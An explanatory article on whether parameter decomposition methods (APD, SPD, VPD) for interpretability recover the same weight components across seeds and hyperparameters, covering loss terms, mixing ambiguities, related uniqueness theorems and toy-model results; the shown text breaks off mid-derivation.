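# Identifiability of parameter decompositions: seeds, hyperparameters and the size of components

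## How a network's weights are split into components

Parameter decomposition methods rewrite a trained neural network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. The weights are large tables of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the network has learned. Ideally each component belongs to a mechanism, a part of the network that does one recognisable job, such as closing a bracket or choosing between "his" and "her". The question of identifiability is whether running such a method twice on the same network gives the same components.

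There is some reason to expect that repeated decompositions of the same network won't agree. A table of numbers can be written as a sum of other tables in endlessly many ways, much as 10 is both 3 + 7 and 4 + 6. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that the weights alone do not determine which pieces correspond to anything the model does. People who look for "the mechanisms" of a network usually assume there is one set to find. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, suggest testing this assumption by repeating the decomposition under different conditions. They regard convergence between the runs as only a hint that the decomposition has found the right objects.

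Two runs can differ in their seed or their hyperparameters. The seed is the number that initialises the random number generator, so it determines the components' values before training, among other things. A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher picks in advance, such as the number of available components or the strength of the penalty for using them. A decomposition is identifiable if the network, the data and the training objective determine it, apart from differences that have no effect, such as the order of the components.

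### Matrices and rank-one pieces

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers, the activations at that point in the network, into another list that later layers use. Unlike the activations, the weights are the same for every input.

Better-known methods start from the activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using a much wider set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where much of the recent work on parameter decomposition was done, argues that sparse autoencoders decode the inputs and outputs of the computations but not the model itself. These methods are also prone to feature splitting, in which several narrow units replace one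 broad one as the dictionary grows.

Current parameter decomposition methods use rank-one matrices as building blocks. A rank-one matrix is the product $UV^\top$ of two vectors. Given an activation vector $x$, it takes the dot product of $V$ with $x$ and outputs $U$ scaled by the result, so $V$ is called the read vector and $U$ the write vector. A rank-one matrix that forms part of one weight matrix is called a subcomponent. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. Doubling $U$ and halving $V$ doesn't change their product, and neither does flipping the sign of both, so pairs of vectors that differ only in these ways describe the same subcomponent.

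The capacity, $C$, is the number of subcomponents the researcher makes available before training. It can exceed the number of rows and columns in the matrix. By contrast, singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, uses only as many pieces as the matrix's rank. The extra subcomponents are included because networks seem to represent more features in their activations than the activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. A method limited to the rank could not give each feature its own piece.

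Training never gets the sum exactly right. The Delta component is the remainder of a weight matrix after one subtracts its subcomponents:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top$$

The subcomponents and the Delta component add up to the original weights by definition. A mechanism may need more than one subcomponent and may span several matrices. After training, a separate clustering step groups subcomponents into components, each of which is treated as one mechanism.

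Bushnaq and colleagues set four aims for a decomposition. The parts should sum to the weights. The network should need as few parts as possible on any one input. Removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. Each part should also be simple, meaning that it involves as little computational machinery as possible. Goodfire illustrates the second and third aims with the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this fact from the weights should do no harm on a prompt that has nothing to do with it.

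The simplicity requirement rules out treating the whole network as one big component. The "any combination" clause covers pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one moves the score by 5. A method that only tested removing all supposedly unneeded pieces at once could classify both as unneeded. Under the stricter rule, both count as needed because removing either one alone changes the score.

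### One training step

The current method is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It adjusts the $U$ and $V$ vectors by gradient descent over 400,000 steps, while the network under study (the target model) stays fixed.

In the main run that Bushnaq and colleagues report, each step begins with 64 stretches of text, each 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The target model processes them and produces, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. A second network takes the target model's activations as input and predicts a causal importance $g$ for every subcomponent at every position. This number measures how much the subcomponent is needed there, from 0 (it can be removed) to 1 (it must be kept). The second network is an eight-layer transformer. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the target model has.

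Next come the masks. A mask is the factor by which a subcomponent is multiplied in a test run of the network, and the formula is

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad r \in [0,1].$$

If $g = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever $r$ is, and the subcomponent stays in full. If $g = 0$, the mask equals $r$ and can be anything from complete removal to no removal. With $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$ it is 0.6. The Delta component always has $g = 0$, since the network is never supposed to need it. The masks define a new weight matrix,

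$$W' = \sum_{c} m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta,$$

and this matrix differs from one position in the text to the next, because the causal importances do. On each step VPD masks only a random selection of the weight matrices and leaves the others in their original state, which exposes the pieces to a wider variety of removals.

The masked network then reads the same text, and the reconstruction loss measures how far its predictions have drifted:

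$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\; f(x_b \mid W'_b)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts $x_b$ in the batch, $f$ is the network's output, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. VPD computes this loss for two kinds of masks. The first uses values of $r$ drawn uniformly at random. For the second, an optimiser adjusts $r$ to make the loss as large as it can within the range that the causal importances allow. The optimiser makes three small adjustments per step and carries its values of $r$ over to the next batch, so the adjustments accumulate.

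Reconstruction alone would settle on a useless answer. With every $g$ at 1, every subcomponent stays in place, the output hardly changes, and the decomposition has singled out nothing. The importance-minimality loss therefore charges for causal importance wherever it occurs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{s} \,(g_{i,s})^{p}$$

Here $i$ runs over all $N$ token positions in the batch, and $s$ over the subcomponents of every weight matrix. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A causal importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01 at the start but about 0.4 by the end, so the loss gets closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. Starting at a low $p$ makes the optimisation harder.

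The objective has two more terms. The frequency-minimality loss further penalizes subcomponents that are important very often, which favors splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. The Delta penalty is the mean square of the entries in the Delta components, and it keeps the remainder small.

Gradient descent on the weighted total loss then jointly updates the $U$ and $V$ vectors and the network that predicts causal importance. The researcher chooses the loss coefficients, which set a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity that the target model doesn't determine. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each reconstruction loss a coefficient of 0.5 and the importance-minimality loss one of 0.0002, and they describe the latter as among the most sensitive settings in the method. Setting it too high makes the reconstruction poor, while setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents in use at once.

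### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each APD component had as many parameters as the whole network, and a penalty pushed it towards low rank without restricting it to rank one. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered to the output, kept the $k$ highest-scoring components, and trained their sum to reproduce the target model's output. In practice, it fixed the total number kept across a batch, so some inputs could use more components than others. APD recovered known mechanisms in three small test networks, up to small errors. But each component took as much memory as the entire network, and researchers had to guess $k$.

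*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a method, SPD, that removed $k$. SPD replaced the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents, and replaced the gradient estimates, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component, with learned causal importances. A tiny network for each subcomponent predicted its importance from a single number, the dot product of the subcomponent's read vector with the current activations. SPD then tested these predictions with random masks. Without $k$, the number of subcomponents in use could vary freely from input to input. Bushnaq et al. report that SPD needed less tuning and made smaller errors than APD on the same toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and recovered the expected two-step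 circuit for copying a repeated pattern, though its evaluation was qualitative and task-specific.

VPD's main addition, in April 2026, was adversarially chosen masks. Random masks test the average case. After Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, an optimiser could find permitted masks that made the output worse than random, showing that subcomponents with a causal importance of zero were not really removable. VPD also introduced the frequency-minimality loss and the Delta component, and replaced SPD's many tiny predictors with one large transformer.

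Researchers disagree about how well VPD works on larger models. Its developers called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about in their May 2026 announcement, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Cao and colleagues then tried it on single weight matrices from three larger models. They showed an AI judge four text snippets on which one subcomponent was active and one snippet from a different subcomponent, and asked which was the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B, while their own method scored at least 0.57 on all three. They used the same VPD coefficients throughout, although VPD's developers say these usually need adjusting for each new model. However, Cao and colleagues also ran a variant that tuned the sparsity pressure automatically, and report that it did not change their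 conclusions. It is hard to tell whether the method or the tuning caused VPD's low scores, but it would be rash to assume that findings about a small model hold for large ones.

### The 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the small model on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text. It is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each layer has six weight matrices: four in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and two in the MLP, which processes each position separately. The 24 matrices contain about 28 million weights in total. Most of the other parameters are in the embedding, the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which VPD did not decompose.

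VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for these matrices, 9,728 per layer. About 10,000 were still alive after training, meaning that their mean causal importance was above one in a million. The first layer had 3,709 of these and the second had 848. On average, 205 of the live subcomponents, about 2 per cent, had a causal importance above zero at any one position. This average is the L0 of the decomposition.

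The fit is decent but some way from exact. Cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 2.71 for the target model and 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on and the Delta components left out. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero causal importance raised it to 2.94. The target model reached that level after about 12 per cent of its training compute, so the 205 pieces leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

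The read and write vectors of all the available subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, while the matrices they must add up to contain 28 million. A very wide range of decompositions could therefore add up to the matrices exactly, so any agreement between two runs has to come from losses other than the one for this sum.

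## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves free

Two decompositions can differ in the order of their subcomponents, and in how each subcomponent divides its scale and sign between its two vectors, but these differences don't matter. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a factorization "essentially unique" if every other valid one differs from it only by reordering and rescaling. Comparing the products $UV^\top$, and matching each to its closest counterpart in the other run, removes these differences.

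A more serious freedom changes the subcomponents themselves while their sum stays the same.

### Mixing the pieces

Put the write vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$, and the read vectors as the columns of $V$. If the subcomponents add up exactly to the weight matrix, then $W = UV^\top$. Now take any invertible matrix $R$ with $C$ rows and columns:

$$W = UV^\top = (UR)(R^{-1}V^\top)$$

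The equation holds because $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel. Each new write vector is a linear combination of the old write vectors, and each new read vector is a linear combination of the old read vectors. If $R$ has a single nonzero entry in each row and column, it only reorders and rescales the vectors. Other choices of $R$ generally give different rank-one pieces with the same sum.

$R$ has $C^2$ entries, of which $C$ only set the scale of the pieces. That leaves $C^2 - C$ free numbers, or 2 for two pieces and 2,450 for fifty. The Delta penalty is the same for all these splits, since it depends only on the sum of the pieces. Singular value decomposition singles out one split by requiring the write vectors to be at right angles to each other, and the read vectors likewise, but a network's mechanisms need not meet that requirement.

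The smallest interesting case is the 2×2 identity matrix, which outputs whatever vector it receives. Let $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$, and let $a = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which are the same two directions turned by 45 degrees (with one sign flipped). Then

$$I = e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$I = aa^\top + bb^\top = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

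Cosine similarity measures how closely two objects point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical. For matrices, it is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two matrices' lengths. For $e_1e_1^\top$ and $aa^\top$, only the top-left entries contribute, and the similarity is 0.5. Every other pairing across the two splits also gives 0.5. The vectors $e_1$ and $a$ have a similarity of 0.71, and the matrix similarity is the square of this because both the read and write vectors have turned. The two splits sum to the same matrix, so the similarity of their sums is 1. The same pair of decompositions therefore scores 0.5, 0.71 or 1, depending on whether one compares the component matrices, their vectors or their sums.

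Turning the vectors is only one way to get new pieces. The identity is also

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where two large entries cancel. As far as the sum is concerned, this split is as good as the others.

### How sparsity picks a split

The importance-minimality loss can favor one split over another because it depends on the inputs. Suppose the vectors entering the identity matrix always point along $e_1$ or $e_2$, and later layers need the exact output. On an input along $e_1$, the piece $e_2e_2^\top$ outputs zero, so removing it changes nothing and the network needs only one piece.

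The turned split does worse on the same input. $aa^\top$ outputs $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $bb^\top$ outputs $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the correct answer $(1,0)$ requires both. With every needed piece at a causal importance of 1, this split costs twice as much. Other inputs would give other winners:

| Where the inputs point | Pieces needed with $e_1, e_2$ | Pieces needed with $a, b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
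| Along $e_1$ or $e_2$, one at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Along $a$ or $b$, one at a time | 2 | 1 |
| Anywhere else in the plane | 2 | 2 |

The winning pieces need not be at right angles either. If the inputs point along $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$, the cheapest split has the pieces

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first component outputs zero on $(1,1)$ and the second outputs zero on $(1,0)$. Singular value decomposition cannot return this pair, which is the main reason to expect sparsity to find something that the matrix alone does not determine.

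The preference can be very weak, though. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs point along $e_1$ or $e_2$ and the rest need both directions. The average penalties for the two splits are then 1.99 and 2. With the coefficient of 0.0002 from the main VPD run, the importance-minimality term differs by two millionths. A perfect optimiser would still find the split with the lower penalty, but a training run on random batches might easily miss it.

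### Groups that are always active together

If every input needs both directions, the training loss is the same for both splits. Both pieces have a causal importance of 1, so their masks stay at 1 and the reconstruction losses are equal. The pieces are also equally frequent, so the frequency-minimality loss is equal too. The objective therefore fixes only the sum of the two pieces, and the random seed determines how that sum is split.

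If $k$ subcomponents are needed on exactly the same inputs, any invertible $k \times k$ matrix can mix them without changing their sum or the number in use. So the group can be identifiable even if its individual members are not. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that 50 always-active pieces in one toy network "need not align with any particular basis", since only their sum matters.

Two runs can therefore recover exactly the same mechanism even when their individual pieces have low similarity scores. Suppose both runs find the same group of 50 pieces, with the pieces in each run at right angles, as in the identity example, but the directions in one run are randomly rotated relative to the other. The best match for a piece will have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.13, although the sums of the two groups are identical.

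The tie is exact only when the importances are 1. The sparsity pressure may push them slightly lower, and the masks then shrink the pieces a little at random. This causes more error when the pieces have large entries that cancel. In the example with the tens, each piece has a squared length of 101, compared with 1 for $e_1e_1^\top$ or $aa^\top$. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, fractional importances would discourage the split with the tens but leave all the turned splits tied.

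Some people think a method should split such groups further. In the online discussion of the SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, one commenter argued that if five sparse features pass through a rotation, the important information is in five separate rank-one maps. The reply was that if the network applies one linear transformation to everything, splitting it by feature isn't desirable, and that a matrix should be split when later nonlinearities make different pieces matter on different inputs. This disagreement is about what a mechanism is, so agreement between seeds would not settle it.

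### More pieces than the rank

Using more rank-one components than the matrix's rank allows more ways to sum exactly to $W$. A rank-one 2×2 matrix has three free numbers, ignoring how its scale is split between its two vectors. Two such components have six, and matching the four entries of $W$ leaves two free. Three components leave five. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each extra rank-one component adds 3,839 free numbers.

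For example, the 2×2 identity matrix is also the sum of three pieces $\tfrac23 u_iu_i^\top$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. In the SPD discussion, one participant put an upper limit on the number of useful pieces: "There can't be more circuits than weights." This limit is higher than the rank, since a 2×2 matrix has four weights but a rank of at most two.

The importance-minimality loss removes much of this extra freedom. On most inputs the network needs all three of the 120-degree pieces, so the penalty is 3, whereas with two pieces it would be 2. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly point out that if a needed piece is split in two, both halves are still needed, so each keeps an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles. In a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, by contrast, replacing an activation of 1 with two activations of 0.5 lowers the penalty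 from 1 to 0.5.

However, spare pieces would allow a cheat if training tested only the removal of all unneeded pieces at once. Suppose the inputs are $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. One could create a piece $u_iu_i^\top$ for each input and label it important only on that input. Each piece reproduces its own input exactly, so each input needs only one piece, whereas a genuine split of the identity needs two on at least some of the inputs. The three pieces add up to $1.5I$, and a filler piece of $-0.5I$, labelled as never needed, brings the total back to $I$.

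Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version, a lookup table with a made-up component for every data point, and point out that one can build it without looking inside the target model. The lookup table fails once the masks can leave some unneeded pieces in place. On input $u_1$, for instance, leaving in $u_2u_2^\top$ adds $-\tfrac12u_2$ to the output. So besides checking accuracy, the masking losses exclude whole families of decompositions that satisfy the sum condition and look very sparse.

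The training objective can also allow unrelated circuits to be merged. Two such circuits may have weights whose sum is still rank one, for example because they share a write vector. If the network uses them on different inputs, the loss is no higher with one merged subcomponent than with two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction with 64 circuits in layers of width 21, where merging the circuits into eight rank-one subcomponents doesn't increase the importance-minimality loss. They also saw signs of such merging in some VPD runs, where a subcomponent did one job when its dot product with the activations was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

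The frequency-minimality loss breaks this tie. For a subcomponent that is fully important on a fraction $f$ of the $N$ positions in a batch, it charges

$$f\log_2(1+fN).$$

With 32,768 positions, the penalty is about 7.0 for a merged piece that is active half the time, and about 6.5 in total for two separate pieces that are each active a quarter of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the form of this penalty largely by trial and error, though they also give an argument based on how precisely one must specify frequently used pieces. They aren't confident that it is the best choice. Whether the objective favors merged or separate pieces therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to measure simplicity.

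### When any sparsity pressure would be enough

A decomposition that depended on the exact strength of the sparsity penalty would be hard to regard as a property of the network. In a footnote to the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the strength wouldn't matter. Any coefficient above zero, however small, should make the desired decomposition the global optimum if three conditions hold:

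- the loss has no noise from batches;
- the arithmetic has unlimited precision;
- inactive mechanisms have no effect at all on the output.

They give no proof, but the reasoning is simple. If the desired decomposition reconstructs the output perfectly, its only loss is the sparsity penalty. With a tiny coefficient, this penalty breaks ties among perfect reconstructions in favor of those that use the fewest pieces. The remark concerns only which decomposition has the lowest loss. Gradient descent may not find that decomposition, and others may have the same loss. For example, the always-active identity matrix has tied optima at every coefficient.

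Real training violates all three conditions. Batches are finite, masks are sampled, and computers round numbers. More computation could reduce these errors, but the third condition fails in the network itself whenever circuits are in superposition. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues explain that each inactive circuit can add a little interference. These contributions have different signs and mostly cancel, so the network still works.

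Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, with random signs. Their sum will typically have a magnitude of around 1, but an adversary who removes all the negative contributions can raise it to about 50. Strictly speaking, these circuits affect the output, and a penalty close to zero would not justify ignoring them.

The coefficient therefore has to be large enough to discard interference but small enough to keep weak but useful mechanisms. SPD's developers suggest estimating how large the interference should be and accepting reconstruction errors up to about that size. This is sensible, but it requires deciding what counts as interference and what counts as a mechanism, and the footnote's argument no longer shows that the coefficient is irrelevant.

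### Uniqueness theorems for related problems

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026), a paper on interpretability, splits identifiability into two questions: whether the object is well defined independently of coordinates, and whether finite data are enough to recover it. Mathematicians have answered both questions for some problems that resemble parameter decomposition.

The closest analogue is sparse coding, which explains each data vector as a combination of a few elements from an unknown dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the dictionary and the combinations can be unique up to order and scale. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that no two different combinations of at most $k$ elements give the same vector. The data must also contain enough varied combinations.

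Their proof is short when each data vector uses one element and the data include one example of each element. Any other dictionary that also uses one element per vector must contain an element parallel to each example. It can't use the same element for two examples, because the two original elements would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So the other dictionary has the same elements, up to order and scale. The identity matrix is in this situation when each input points along either $e_1$ or $e_2$.

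The guarantees require far more data when more elements are in use at once. For ten elements used two at a time, Hillar and Sommer's basic construction takes 4,050 examples. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduced this to 460 and showed that small errors in the data cause only proportionately small errors in the dictionary. Both formulas include the number of possible combinations, which has more than 400 digits for 205 pieces out of VPD's roughly 10,000 live ones. These amounts of data are sufficient, and much less may be enough in practice, but the formulas can't be used to certify a decomposition of that size.

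Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also requires that the combinations containing a given element have no other element in common. Two elements that always occur together violate this condition. They are like two subcomponents with identical activity, which can mix freely. Overestimating the size of the dictionary weakens the guarantee too. If there are 100 true elements, each appearing in five of the combinations, the theorem guarantees the recovery of only 60 with a dictionary of 110, and of none with a dictionary of 125.

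Could one apply these theorems to a weight matrix? They fit better if the active pieces have to reproduce the matrix's own output. That output is

$$Wx = \sum_c g_c\,(V_c^\top x)\,U_c,$$

which is a sparse combination of write vectors. If the equation held exactly and the inputs were varied enough, Hillar and Sommer's result would determine the write vectors. The read vectors would follow from $W$ if the write vectors were linearly independent. With more pieces than dimensions they can't be, and the read vectors would have to come from the inputs on which each piece is active.

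Cao and colleagues train their decomposition with a loss of this kind, which compares the output of the active pieces with the output of the weight matrix. They also tie each piece to a feature in the activations to narrow the choice further, but they don't prove that the result is unique. VPD is further from the theorem's conditions because it compares only the network's final predictions. Masking can therefore change a matrix's output in any way that doesn't affect those predictions.

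*Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (2018) discusses a claim that matrix decompositions are identifiable only when their pieces are orthogonal, while tensor decompositions can be identifiable with pieces at other angles. The reason is that a third-order tensor is a stack of matrices, and a stack whose matrices share the same rank-one pieces in different proportions constrains $R$ much more than a single matrix does. Causal importances would provide such a stack, with one weighted sum of the pieces for each input. But the target model provides only $W$, and the rest of the stack depends on importances that the method has to learn, so the tensor isn't given in advance.

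Other theorems concern the weights of a whole network. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how tensor methods can recover a network's weights up to trivial ambiguities. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) gives conditions for identifiability based on the Kruskal rank, the largest number $k$ such that any $k$ columns of a matrix are linearly independent. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that the function computed by a ReLU network, which sets negative values to zero, usually determines the weights up to the order and positive scaling of the neurons. In parameter decomposition the weights are already known, and even a uniquely determined matrix can be split into components in infinitely many ways.

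A literature search found no uniqueness theorem for parameter decomposition itself, though one may exist. Such a theorem would have to handle groups with interchangeable members, interference from inactive circuits, and importances that depend on everything later in the network. It would also need to specify which kind of optimum it covers. In *Local identifiability of l_1-minimization dictionary learning* (2015), for example, "locally identifiable" means that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective, so gradient descent could still end up in a different minimum.

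## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

If two decompositions of the same network disagree, either training went wrong in at least one of them or the objective allows more than one solution. Two decompositions can also agree because both are wrong in the same way. Toy models help to tell these cases apart because they are small enough for researchers to work out the mechanisms independently and compare every run with the expected answer.

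The expected answer depends on an argument that may be wrong. Braun and colleagues call the mechanisms they expect in their simplest toy model "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth. Researchers later changed their minds about the ground truth for one matrix in a larger toy model.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition has to copy its input through a bottleneck. In the small version the input is a list of five numbers, called features. Each feature is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ with two rows and five columns compresses the list to two numbers, and its transpose expands them back to five:

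$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Five directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so the columns of the trained $W$ often form a regular pentagon.

Suppose the columns have length 1.2, and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the offsets, the five outputs, in order around the pentagon, are about 1.44, 0.44, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.44. Offsets of −0.44 bring the first output to 1 and the others to zero or below, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Deleting the other four columns of $W$ would give the same result, so this input needs only the first column.

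The expected mechanisms are therefore five rank-one matrices, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, and only those for the active features are needed to compute the output for a given input. Singular value decomposition cannot return all five because it gives at most two rank-one matrices for $W$. The larger version of the toy model has 40 features in 10 dimensions, with two features active on average.

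The small version is an easy test in one respect, because 90 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. This is close to the case where the uniqueness proof for sparse coding is simplest.

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the small network. Five of them each learned one column of $W$, and the other 15 shrank to a negligible size. For each column of $W$, they found the subcomponent column with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities to get the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Cosine similarity ignores length, so they also divided the length of each matched column by the length of the corresponding column of $W$. Braun and colleagues had used the same two measures for APD.

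| Toy model | APD: MMCS | APD: length ratio | SPD: MMCS | SPD: length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The standard deviation of every SPD similarity rounds to 0.000. The paper doesn't specify whether this is the variation between columns or between runs, and it gives no separate figures for each seed, but Bushnaq and colleagues state that the result is robust to different training seeds. If each run matches the true columns this closely, the runs must also match each other closely.

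APD got the directions almost right but made the columns about a tenth too short in the small network. Its components still added up to $W$, so the missing part of each column had to be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on component size conflicted with accurate reconstruction, and that each component learned a little of the other mechanisms to reproduce interference noise. This error is systematic, so two APD runs could agree closely and both be wrong. SPD penalizes causal importance instead of size, so its pieces can keep their full length.

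APD worked only for a narrow range of hyperparameters. Braun and colleagues describe training on the small network as very brittle. They got their result only after computing the gradient estimates from APD's reconstruction instead of the target model, a change that did not help with their other toy models. They attribute the brittleness to heavy interference between features in only two dimensions, and had less trouble with larger toy models.

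Another setting was $k$, the average number of components to keep per input. The reported runs used 0.211 for the small network and 1 for the larger one, whereas the obvious choice, the average number of active features, would have been 0.25 and 2. Even perfect knowledge of the data would not have given the values used by simple calculation.

SPD has no $k$, but it needed some tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues set the coefficient of the importance-minimality loss to 0.003 for the small network and 0.0001 for the larger one.

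### An identity matrix in the middle

To test whether SPD would split a plain linear map by feature, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix at the bottleneck:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b)$$

For five features in two dimensions, the expected decomposition has five pieces for $W$ and two for $I$. Five pieces, one for each corner of the pentagon, could also add up to $I$, but they would incur a larger penalty because every input would need all five.

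SPD found the expected five and two subcomponents, and the rest were negligible. In the larger network, it split the identity into ten pieces. APD failed to find the mechanisms, although Braun and colleagues had argued that its losses would favor keeping a linear map as one component.

The table gives similarity scores only for $W$, because the two pieces of the identity are active together on almost every input and can therefore mix freely.

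In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) likewise see no reason for the individual pieces of a higher-rank mechanism to match across random initialisations. They also decomposed this toy model with a targeted method, which looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs and leaves everything else in the Delta component. When the second feature was the only target, the identity matrix yielded one piece, which mapped that feature's direction to itself. With three features as targets, the method recovered the whole rank-two identity, so the same matrix can contribute one piece or two depending on the data.

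Their targeted method also has to train on ordinary inputs. When they ran SPD on the second feature alone, the pieces were correct for that feature but arbitrary for the other four, because those four were always zero in the training data and nothing constrained the weights that read them.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues' toy model of compressed computation has 100 input features and has to compute

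$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

for each of them. Each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. The network first represents every feature as a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from this space into 50 neurons, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ writes their results back.

The trained network shares its neurons among all 100 functions, which gives a lower loss than assigning one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignoring the rest. Braun and colleagues avoid calling this superposition because they suspect it depends less on sparse inputs than superposition does. The results may therefore not carry over to networks with true superposition.

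The researchers agree about the input matrix. Both APD and SPD produced one piece for each of the 100 functions, and each piece used nearly the same neurons as the target model uses for that function. For SPD, the count of 100 is weak evidence by itself, because Bushnaq and colleagues had made exactly 100 subcomponents available. Later SPD runs on deeper versions of the network are stronger evidence, because they had 400 or 500 subcomponents available and still used about 100. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 features and recovered exactly the three corresponding pieces.

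The methods disagree about the output matrix. APD split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which became active together even when the input had only one active feature. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single rank-50 component that makes up the whole matrix, with no preferred way to divide it. They had originally considered both answers possible.

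They conclude that APD's answer was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. APD kept 1.28 components per input, although only one feature is active on average. Braun and colleagues chose the higher value so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than kept components. As a side effect, APD spread some functions over several components. Lowering $k$ to 1 reduced this, but then more components each performed two functions. In the two-layer version of the network, restricting the components to rank one in each matrix almost removed the trade-off.

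A rough calculation suggests that this $k$ could have forced APD to split the output matrix. If $W_{\text{out}}$ works as a whole, the network needs it whenever any feature is active, which happens on 63 per cent of inputs. Giving it its own component, in addition to one for each active function, would require an average of about 1.63 components per input, but APD kept only 1.28. However, $k$ may not be the only cause. APD's simplicity loss penalizes the rank of every active component, so a rank-50 component incurs a large penalty. Braun and colleagues report that the loss coefficients influenced the results more than $k$ did, whereas the SPD paper describes $k$ as extremely sensitive.

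Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that SPD's pieces match the target model's use of its neurons more closely, and that some APD components partly computed a second function. A short argument shows why SPD could not have returned 100 self-sufficient output pieces at all. Let $h_i$ be the neurons' activations when only feature $i$ is active. A rank-one piece that handles this function alone has to give the same output as $W_{\text{out}}$ on $h_i$, so it must have the form

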